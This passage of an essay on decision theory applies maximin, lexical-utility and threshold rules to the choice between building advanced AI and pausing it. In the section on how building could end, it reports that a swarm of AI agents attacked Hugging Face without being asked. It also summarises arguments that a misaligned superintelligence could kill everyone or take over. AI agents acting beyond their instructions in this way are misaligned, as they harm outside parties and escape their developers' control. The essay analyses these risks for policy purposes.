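Lowering the threshold doesn't help either. Simon thought that aspiration levels fall when people have trouble finding a satisfactory option. If the government starts at −50 and gradually lowers its standard until some plan has no failures, the pause passes first, at −96, and it is also the maximin choice. If the government lowers the standard 10 points at a time, no plan passes at −90 and all three pass at −100, so the step size determines how many plans count as good enough.

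Thresholds have one advantage when outcomes are unranked. Someone who cannot say whether extinction or a lasting despotism is worse may still be sure that both are unacceptable. They can then reject any plan that risks either, as long as some other plan risks neither. If every plan risks one or the other, the threshold gives them no way to choose, and the smallest-shortfall test requires the comparison they could not make.

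### Lexical utilities

Some defenders of the precautionary principle build a threshold into expected utility theory. In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a model with two utility functions, which Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out and criticizes. The first function, u₁, is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. If p(sᵢ | A) is the probability of state sᵢ when we choose option A, each function has its own expected value:

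EU₁(A) = Σᵢ p(sᵢ | A) × u₁(A, sᵢ)

EU₂(A) = Σᵢ p(sᵢ | A) × u₂(A, sᵢ)

We should choose B over A exactly when

EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

Since u₁ is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, EU₁ is the negative of the probability of catastrophe. Under this model, we should therefore minimize that probability first, and consider ordinary costs and benefits only if the probabilities are equal. This absolute priority is called *lexical* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

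Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why treating catastrophe as infinitely bad, the more obvious way to give it absolute priority, fails. Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs. The first has a 20 percent chance of killing the patient, the second has a 1 percent chance, and the third has a tiny chance. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may choose any of them. With lexical utilities, the third drug is best because it is least likely to kill the patient.

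The lexical model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which implies that a high enough chance of something better can make any risk worth taking. Dropping continuity lets the model avoid Peterson's second theorem, which depends on a similar assumption about trade-offs.

To apply the model to the running example, we need probabilities, which maximin doesn't use. Suppose that anything below −50 is catastrophic, and that the three states have probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent whichever plan the government chooses. Every plan then has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so EU₁ is −0.1 for all of them. With the table's values for u₂, EU₂ is 38 for building quickly, 11.2 for building slowly and −15.6 for the pause, so under the model the government should build quickly.

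Now suppose that the pause would lower the probability of state 1 from 10 to 9.9 percent. Under the model, the government should then choose the pause, however much it gives up in the other states. In both cases, the differences between the three catastrophes' values (−100, −98 and −96) don't affect EU₁, because u₁ is −1 for each of them.

Later versions of the model are more general. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, ask how to divide resources among several catastrophic risks. According to Stefánsson, their model allows several catastrophes to occur together and its rule is to minimize the expected number, but it treats them all as equally bad. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) offer a generalization that allows for *ethical* catastrophes. Their example is the exclusion of men who have sex with men from donating blood, a precaution against HIV that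 may itself amount to discrimination. If a precaution against one kind of catastrophe can cause another, we need to know how the two compare.

### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that any lexical model of precaution has one of three unattractive results. Either the smallest possible difference in harm can have an extreme effect on the verdict, or the model permits choice cycles, or it sometimes forbids every available option.

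His main example is a government deciding whether to lock down the economy early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose it regards 10,000 patients in need of intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth that risk. Then a maverick expert, whom everyone considers the least trustworthy in the field, predicts 10,000, and there is some chance that he is right. Under the model, no economic gain, however large, could now justify staying open.

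The verdict is *hypersensitive*, because one extra patient changes it completely. A defender could reply that the 10,000th patient does matter that much, because this patient makes the difference between a catastrophe and something less. Stefánsson thinks this needs an explanation, and the only one he finds at all plausible is that hospitals have exactly 9,999 intensive-care places. But even then, only one person would go without care, and each patient would face an average risk of 1 in 10,000 of being that person. This hardly explains why some benefit could justify risking 9,999 patients when no benefit could justify risking 10,000.

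Steel and Bartha suggest, in a discussion of triage, that each patient's death might count as a catastrophe. That would avoid an arbitrary threshold, but Stefánsson replies that a single death is not a catastrophe from society's point of view, which is what matters for public policy. It also doesn't help to say that each extra patient makes the outcome worse by more than the last, until the badness becomes infinite at 10,000, because one extra patient would still make an extreme difference.

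The natural response is to say that "catastrophe" is vague, so that no single patient turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophic one. But this leads to a cycle:

1. Policy 0 would put at most 5,000 patients in intensive care, which is definitely not a catastrophe.
2. Each later policy adds one patient and a further economic gain. Since one patient cannot make the difference, some gain is large enough to make each policy better than the one before.
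3. Policy 10,000 would put 15,000 patients in intensive care, which is definitely a catastrophe.
4. No economic gain can compensate for risking a definite catastrophe when a safe option is available, so policy 0 is better than policy 10,000.

The government should therefore choose each policy over the one before it, and the first over the last. This is particularly awkward for supporters of the lexical model, who had offered it as a coherent, transitive version of the precautionary principle.

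To break the cycle, a defender could say that somewhere in the middle it is indeterminate whether the next policy is better. Stefánsson asks what a government may do when choosing between two such neighbouring policies. If it may choose either, it can still go round the cycle one permissible step at a time. If it may choose neither, it is paralysed, since those are the only options. And if it is indeterminate whether it may choose either, we have to ask how to act under that indeterminacy, and we face the same possible answers again.

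Supervaluationists can also reply that every way of making "catastrophe" precise draws a sharp line somewhere, so there are no cycles. But this leads back to hypersensitivity, because it is then definitely true that one extra patient makes an extreme difference, even though it is indeterminate which patient does.

Of the three results, hypersensitivity seems the easiest to accept. Leximin is hypersensitive too, because of how it treats exact ties. A sharp threshold at least produces consistent advice, and real forecasts are rarely precise enough to distinguish 9,999 patients from 10,000. But a government that adopts a sharp threshold should not claim that it marks a deep moral difference.

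### Risks too small to count

Stefánsson's second version of the trilemma concerns probabilities, so it applies even if the catastrophe has a sharp boundary. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the German biochemistry professor Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Courts dismissed the critics' lawsuits, and CERN's own review found no danger.

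Stefánsson thinks CERN and the courts were right, but that they could not justifiably be 100 percent certain. If the experiment had any chance of ending humanity, and cancelling it had none, the lexical model implies that CERN should have cancelled it, whatever the benefits. If cancelling also carried some risk of extinction, the model implies that CERN should have chosen the option with the lower risk, however small the difference. When "catastrophe" means extinction, the model therefore implies Bostrom's Maxipok.

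Lawyers call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. The lexical model could include a threshold for such risks, but the trilemma would return. With a sharp threshold, the testimony of one more dissenting professor could push the probability just above it and rule out the experiment. With a vague threshold, we get another cycle. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a higher GDP in exchange for a negligible risk of extinction, then a still higher GDP for a very slightly greater risk, and so on. Each offer looks better than the last, until the government has accepted a risk that is definitely not negligible.

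Smith defends ignoring some small risks, because otherwise nobody could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. If the drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, and lives have lexical priority over headaches, the friend must put up with the headache. A threshold of 1 in 5 million would permit the drive.

But he also shows how unstable such thresholds can be. Suppose one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If you give your friend a pill at random, the chance of handing over the poisoned one is below the threshold, so you may ignore it. But the chance of handing over any particular painkiller is just as small, so if we list each pill as a separate outcome, we would have to ignore them all.

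A threshold can exclude catastrophes in the same way. Suppose that advanced AI could cause extinction in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The total risk is 10 percent, but a government that lists them separately and ignores anything below 1 in 5,000 will ignore all of them. The threshold should therefore apply to the total probability of catastrophe, which requires deciding in advance which outcomes to group together.

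New evidence is also a problem, because it can raise the probability of an ignored outcome above the threshold. In another of Smith's examples, an action has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 99, 0.99 and 0.01 percent, and the threshold is 0.1 percent, so we ignore the third. If we then learn that the first will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 1 percent and we have to consider it again. We can do this only if we kept a record of the outcomes we ignored.

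Smith's own solution is to measure some risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Stefánsson replies that this measure is precise enough to raise the same problem, because a slight difference in abnormality could still determine whether a catastrophe counts.

### A good enough approximation

Stefánsson says that Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical model mainly as an accurate description of how people reason about precaution. They and Steel also argue, on practical grounds, that the probabilities and utilities in many high-stakes decisions are too indeterminate for standard decision theory to be much use. Even if some benefit could in principle outweigh a risk of catastrophe, a benefit that large may not be realistically available. A simple model that gives catastrophe absolute priority may then be close enough to the truth, and may lead to better decisions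 than a theoretically superior model that requires figures nobody has.

Stefánsson largely accepts this. He describes his objections as theoretical and admits that they depend on unrealistically exact predictions and unusual sets of options. The practical defence is strongest when one option clearly risks catastrophe and another clearly does not, because the exact threshold then matters little. It is much weaker when every option risks catastrophe. In the running example, treating −100 and −96 as equally catastrophic removes the only respect in which the pause is better.

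### Is extinction a sharp threshold?

Extinction may be a better place for a threshold than a number of hospital patients. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that the difference between extinction and near-extinction may be one of kind and not degree. If so, a sharp threshold there would reflect a real difference. But he also mentions that a referee objected, asking whether the badness of extinction depends on how many people will ever live, in which case the difference would be one of degree.

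The total view supports the referee. Suppose one war kills everyone at once, and another leaves 100 survivors who live for 40 more years without having children. Humanity dies out in both cases, and the second outcome contains at most 4,000 more years of human life. Now suppose the survivors have children and their descendants die out after 1,000 years. On the total view, this is still much closer in value to immediate extinction than to a long future. The value of an outcome on this view depends mostly on how much of the future survives, which is a matter of degree.

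Someone who values the survival of humanity for its own sake can draw a sharper line, at the death of the last person. But this line doesn't separate the first war from the second, or extinction in 2035 from extinction in 2060. And any despotism falls short of the line, however much torture it involves. To count the worst despotisms as catastrophes, we need a second threshold somewhere in the series of ever milder regimes from Broome's argument, and that threshold would be vague.

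Stewart adds that drawing any substantive line between catastrophic and other outcomes requires strong assumptions about how we can measure them. If E and D are unranked because survival and freedom have no precise exchange rate, it may also be indeterminate which of them falls below a given line. In the earlier exchange-rate model, D has a value of −60 and E a value between −50 and −70. With a threshold of −55, D is definitely catastrophic, but it is indeterminate whether E is.

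### Robust satisficing

Researchers who advise on long-term policy use thresholds differently. They work on *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts can list many possible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. For such cases, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend *robust satisficing*, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

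Mogensen and Thorstad examine the version associated with Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts run computer simulations of how each policy would perform in many possible futures. In one study, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and a combination of the two. They represented the possible futures with 1,611 combinations of assumptions and measured each policy by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy in each future.

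If we judge outcomes state by state, robust satisficing resembles counting failures, except that some states may count for more than others. It can also use the set R of all probability functions that fit the evidence. Let S(x) be the set of functions in R on which option x has a satisfactory expected value. The rule then selects the option for which S(x) makes up the largest part of R.

We can apply this to the running example by ignoring state 2 and letting p be the probability of state 1, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest p at which each plan's expected value still reaches the threshold.

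| Threshold | Build quickly | Build slowly | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 34% | 9% |
| −50 | 74% | 68% | 57% |
| −97 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

If equal ranges of p count equally, building quickly is the most robust plan at the first two thresholds, and the pause is the most robust at −97. Building quickly remains the most robust until the threshold falls to about −91, at which point an option can count as satisfactory even if it is 95 percent likely to end in catastrophe.

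Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each probability function in R is like a voter. The main alternative, which chooses the option that is *best* on the largest part of R, is like plurality voting. Suppose that 40 percent of voters favour a carbon tax and 60 percent favour combining it with a subsidy. The combined policy wins, but if it comes in two versions that split its supporters evenly, the tax wins by 40 percent to 30. Approval voting avoids this, as long as people who approve of one version approve of both.

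The argument supports a fixed threshold. If the standard for "satisfactory" does not depend on which options are available, robust satisficing satisfies contraction consistency. Robust Decision Making usually defines a satisfactory outcome as one with low regret, which depends on the alternatives, so adding or removing an option can change the choice among the others.

Regret has another drawback when catastrophe is unavoidable. In the running example, building quickly has regrets of 4, 0 and 0 in the three states, building slowly has regrets of 2, 10 and 40, and the pause has regrets of 0, 20 and 80. If a regret of up to 10 is satisfactory, building quickly is satisfactory in every state, including the one in which it leads to −100. Mogensen and Thorstad object that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable,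 we would call that a catastrophe even if we learned that it had become inevitable.

A fixed threshold correctly classes −100, −98 and −96 as catastrophes, so it cannot help the government choose among them. Regret distinguishes between the plans, but only by leaving out the part of the catastrophe they share.

Robust satisficing may also rely implicitly on probabilities. To say that one part of R is larger than another, we need a way to measure them, and this looks like assigning probabilities to probability functions. If we can do that, we can average the functions. For example, if every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 50 percent, and we could use that figure to maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the functions in R need not be rival candidates for the one correct probability function, in which case a measure of R is not a probability. They admit that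 some readers may be unpersuaded, and that the problem is harder to avoid when the rule counts states directly, since exactly one state is the true one.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws and company policies on AI set thresholds for which harms count as catastrophic. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company assesses its models for dangerous capabilities. The figures below are from the versions dated as shown.

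| Text | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| RAISE Act (June 2025) | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people | At least $1 billion in damages |
| Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

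Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the harm must also come about in particular ways, such as through AI's help in making biological weapons. The thresholds are low because they are meant to identify the risks that developers must assess, report or guard against. Grouping very unequal disasters together doesn't matter for that purpose.

These thresholds don't help compare catastrophes that threaten a whole civilization. A war that killed 99 percent of 8 billion people would cause about 158 million times SB 53's figure of 50 deaths, and extinction would cause 160 million times that figure. Both clearly qualify under all three texts. A lasting despotism might not qualify if its rulers took power without killing many people or destroying much property, because none of these figures measures the loss of freedom.

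The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create unprecedented new ones. The levels do not rank harms by size, because existing and new ways of causing harm could lead to the same number of deaths.

A higher threshold could separate some of these outcomes. If we set it at 7.95 billion deaths, extinction would qualify and the war that killed 99 percent would not. But a war that fell one death short of the threshold would not qualify either, and any two extinctions would still count as the same.

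## Building or pausing advanced AI under each rule

So far the hypothetical government has used invented values. It can instead apply a worst-case rule to the specific claims that people in the real AI debate make about how badly building and pausing could end.

### How building could end

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, would almost certainly kill everyone. They say that developers can't precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train, and that a superintelligence whose goals left no place for people could kill us all. Nobody has built such a system, so the argument rests mainly on reasoning about how training works.

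In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, relies more on an actual incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow as AI became more powerful. The incident hurt nobody and cost little. It is good evidence that agents can act together in ways their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence about extinction.

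People might also permanently lose control of AI but survive. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that deploying a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would kill everyone. A worst-case rule must still count extinction as a possible outcome unless we can exclude it.

Barnett (2026) writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that the probability of extinction through AI is very low. He sees no evidence that the good behaviour of current systems is an elaborate deception. He also argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilization of their own, so the disaster would be the deaths of 8 billion people, not the loss of the whole future. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so his low estimate doesn't affect its verdict, but his view of how bad extinction would be could change it.

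### How pausing could end

In an earlier essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett argued that enforcing a long ban might require a lasting despotism. Computing power keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving, so a ban would eventually have to stop people from training advanced AI at very low cost. Barnett concluded that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades might take a global police state, but acknowledged that this is uncertain. The argument has some force against a ban that long, but much less against a pause of a year or two, when only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems.

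Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. He opposes the ban because he doubts that the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough. His objection is therefore partly about probability, which maximin leaves out.

A pause could also shift development to less careful people. Bostrom warns that the work might go underground or move to less cooperative states. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure is a serious problem if only some developers pause, but a smaller one if all the major developers do. If a pause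 could end with careless developers building a deadly AI, then both pausing and building could lead to extinction.

Bostrom adds that a pause would prolong our exposure to other dangers, such as new biological weapons, that more advanced AI might help us counter. This is speculative, and he also expects AI just short of human level to be more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them.

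Finally, people would die waiting for cures. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 620 million in a decade. Barnett's figure for a ten-year delay is higher, at nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived. Both figures depend on AI bringing effective treatments quickly.

Deaths during a pause rarely affect its worst case. If AI will kill everyone no matter when it is built, a person who dies of old age during a pause has lived longer than they would have without one. The deaths matter in states where AI would have been safe, so under leximin they count only if the worst cases tie.

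### Short pauses, conditional pauses and bans

The worst case of pausing depends on how long the pause lasts and what would end it.

| Kind | Proposal | Possible worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause | Bostrom: months or a few years, once human-level AI exists but before its full release | AI kills everyone slightly later; unused computing power makes later progress more sudden and dangerous |
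| Conditional pause | Stop until an agreement or safety standard is in place | Rivals build first; the conditions never come about |
| Indefinite ban | Yudkowsky and Soares: a treaty with no end date | Lasting despotism; war over enforcement; a secret project builds deadly AI |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, that similarly calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until certain conditions hold.

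Even the indefinite ban might not be permanent, because Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

*Pacing the Frontier* does not call for any of these. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, in case the world needs them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses the difference between preparing to intervene and intervening now.

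Amodei's proposals also amount to building more slowly. In the second essay, published at the end of November 2026, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

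Governments seem unlikely to agree to a real pause. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down and that China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold China back. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful, arguing in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible.

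A temporary pause can also become permanent. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for a planned three months, but the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Biologists, by contrast, soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Barnett uses both examples to argue that we cannot count on a temporary AI pause to end. Under maximin, a short pause that could become a ban has the ban's worst cases as well as its own, however unlikely that change is.

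Some short pauses avoid this problem. Bostrom describes one in which the leading developer uses up its lead by taking extra precautions. This pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that the leaders are currently only a few months ahead, so such a pause could not last long.

### The judgement that switches each verdict

Suppose that the worst case of a ban is a lasting despotism (D) and the worst case of building is extinction (E). Suppose also that building has the better second-worst outcome, perhaps a costly cyberattack, while under the ban hundreds of millions of people die of diseases that AI could have cured. If we judge D to be slightly less bad than E, the rules give these verdicts:

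| Rule | Verdict | Judgement that would switch it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leximin | Ban | D is at least as bad as E |
| Epsilon-maximin | Ban, if the gap is larger than ε | The gap is too small to matter, so ε should be at least as large |
| Satisficing threshold | Ban, if D is acceptable and E is not | Both are acceptable, or neither is |
| Leximin over completions | Ban, if D is less bad on every admissible ranking | On some admissible ranking D is at least as bad as E, so the rule permits building too |

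The threshold rule here rejects a plan if its worst case is unacceptable, and compares second-worst outcomes if it rejects both plans or neither. Few people would call a lasting despotism acceptable, so the rule would usually reject both plans and compare their second-worst outcomes.

Under exact leximin, opponents of a ban could win by arguing that it could lead to a lasting despotism, and that this would be worse than extinction. But they would also have to show that building could not lead to one. A government or company that built superintelligence first might use it to seize power permanently. If both plans could lead to despotism, and despotism is worse than extinction, their worst cases may be much the same, and details such as how harsh each regime would be could decide which plan the rule favors.

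### Who gains from a tolerance

We can use Bostrom's life expectancy figures to test which plan a tolerance helps. He assumes that people alive today will live 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With safe superintelligence they would live about 1,400, because medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Using his figures means counting only existing people and only the length of their lives.

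The three options are building now, pausing for two years and banning AI indefinitely. In state 1, AI kills everyone as soon as anyone builds it, and the ban breaks down after ten years. People live an average of 0 more years if AI is built now, 2 with the pause and 9 with the ban. The last figure is below 10 because some people die of other causes first. In state 3, AI is already safe, and the averages are 1,400, 1,334 and 40. The pause lowers the average because about 5 percent of people die during it.

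The people quoted above disagree most about what lies between these extremes, so state 2 comes in three versions:

- **Two years are enough.** AI would be deadly now, but two more years of research make it safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.
- **Pausing backfires.** AI would be safe if today's developers built it now, but under either a pause or a ban, careless developers build a deadly version instead.
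- **Many years are needed.** AI would still be deadly after two years, as Lifland fears, but a ban holds. In this version we also change state 1, so that enforcing the ban starts a war that kills everyone after one year.

The table gives each plan's worst and second-worst outcomes in average years of life left.

| Version | Build now | Two-year pause | Ban | Exact leximin | ε = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
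| Two years are enough | 0, 0 | 2, 1,334 | 9, 40 | Ban | Pause |
| Pausing backfires | 0, 1,400 | 2, 2 | 9, 9 | Ban | Build |
| Many years are needed | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 40 | Pause | Ban |

With a tolerance of 10 years, all the worst cases tie, so the rule picks the plan with the best second-worst outcome. That plan is the pause in one version, building in another and the ban in the third. The rule ranks plans only by their outcomes, so if two plans swapped all their outcomes, they would also swap places in the ranking.

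In a particular dispute, however, we can predict who stands to lose from a tolerance, because it can only take away the advantage of the plan with the best worst case. People who support a plan for its better worst case, whether they favor a ban or building, should be suspicious when someone proposes a larger ε.

Incomparability similarly favors neither side. If extinction and despotism are incomparable, supporters of a ban can no longer argue that extinction is worse, nor can opponents argue that despotism is. The choice then depends on the second-worst outcomes under some rules and on the set of admissible completions under others.

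### Finding where the verdict changes

A government could take six steps to check how much its choice depends on these judgements. The results below are for the version in which two years are enough.

1. **List the worst cases.** Write down each plan's worst and second-worst outcomes, who predicts them and on what evidence. Leave out any state in which all the plans do equally badly. Suppose we added a state in which an asteroid kills everyone tomorrow. All three worst cases would be 0, and the second-worst outcomes would be 0, 2 and 9, so with ε = 10 the ban would win instead of the pause. Exact leximin would choose the ban with or without the asteroid.
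2. **Apply the small-improvement test.** Make each worst case slightly better and then slightly worse, and see whether the ranking changes. Extinction after two years and extinction after ten are easy to rank on this scale. If the ban's worst case is a despotism instead, and neither better nor worse rations make any difference to how it compares with extinction, treat the pair as unranked and skip to step 5, since a tolerance needs a scale.
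3. **Vary ε.** Start at zero and increase it until all the worst cases tie.
4. **Vary the threshold.** Count how many of each plan's outcomes fall below it.
5. **Try the completions.** Place the unranked outcome in every admissible position.
6. **Report where the verdict changes.** Give the points at which a different plan wins, along with the verdict itself.

| What we vary | Ban wins | Two-year pause wins | Building wins |
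|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ε | Below about 7 years | About 7 years or more | Never |
| Threshold | Above 2 and up to 9 years | Above 40 and up to 1,334 years | Above 1,334 years |
| Position of a despotism that replaces the ban's worst case | Better than extinction in two years | No better than extinction in two years | Never |

At thresholds of up to 2 years and between 9 and 40 years, the pause and the ban have equally few failures. Above 40, every outcome of the ban counts as a failure. A government that uses a threshold therefore has to decide whether an ordinary lifespan is good enough. Someone who accepts the "full cup" view, that living much beyond 70 adds little to a person's good fortune, has a reason to keep the threshold at 40 or below. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence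 might cure.

Building never wins in the last row because the pause always has a better worst case, extinction two years later. If the pause could also lead to the despotism and building could not, the rule would permit building on any ranking that put despotism below immediate extinction, because building would then have the best worst case.

If pausing backfires, however, building wins once ε reaches about 9 years or the threshold rises above 9. So the better choice can depend more on whether a pause makes AI safer than on the exact value of ε, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

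Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are an excellent source of insight. Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety just after human-level AI exists, when researchers can test the real system. Barnett argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed problems as they arose. This is a good reason to doubt the value of a long pause without new systems to study. But in each of his examples, people survived to learn from the accidents, which would not be possible after extinction.

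### Should probabilities decide instead?

A critic could object that the ban beats the two-year pause under exact leximin only because of what happens in state 1, however improbable that state is. If two years of research would almost certainly make AI safe, it seems foolish to give up more than a thousand years of life per person for an extra seven in the worst case. On this view, governments should estimate the probabilities and maximize expected value.

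Bostrom's simplest model does this. If building superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so building beats never building as long as x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence extended the average from 40 years to only 60, x would have to be below a third.

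He also works out how long to wait if research gradually makes AI safer. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction if we build now, r the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after safe superintelligence. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With his life expectancies, and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, we should build immediately if p₀ is 10 percent. If it is 20 percent, we should wait about eight months, and if it is 50 percent, more than nine years.

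People who have thought hard about AI disagree by more than that. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, while Barnett thinks it very unlikely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational, but called any estimate of the best risk to accept "necessarily very speculative". A formula this sensitive to the probabilities cannot settle the dispute while people disagree about them.

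Agreeing on probabilities would not be enough either, because expected value also depends on what we count. Bostrom emphasises that his focus on existing people leaves out other important factors. About two decades earlier, he considered the question from a utilitarian view that included future generations, and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point.

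Average life expectancy can also rise when most people die. If superintelligence were certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would rise from 40 years to 56. That is an improvement by the test in Bostrom's simplest model, though most people would surely consider it monstrous. A worst-case rule would reject it if applied to the worst-off people, but would also favor it if applied only to the average years in each state.

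Disputed probabilities can still be useful, because we may only need to know whether the risk is above or below some level. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Bostrom's life expectancies support both judgements. By his figures, a one-year pause that removed all the risk would be worthwhile if the risk of building now was above about 2.4 percent, and a ten-year pause if it was above about 21 percent.

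The government doesn't need a worst-case rule for a choice if every credible estimate is on the same side of the break-even level. For a ten-year pause, published estimates fall on both sides of that level, which is 21 percent, and nobody can promise that the pause would remove all the risk. The government would still need a way to choose without agreed probabilities, whether leximin, minimax regret or something in between.
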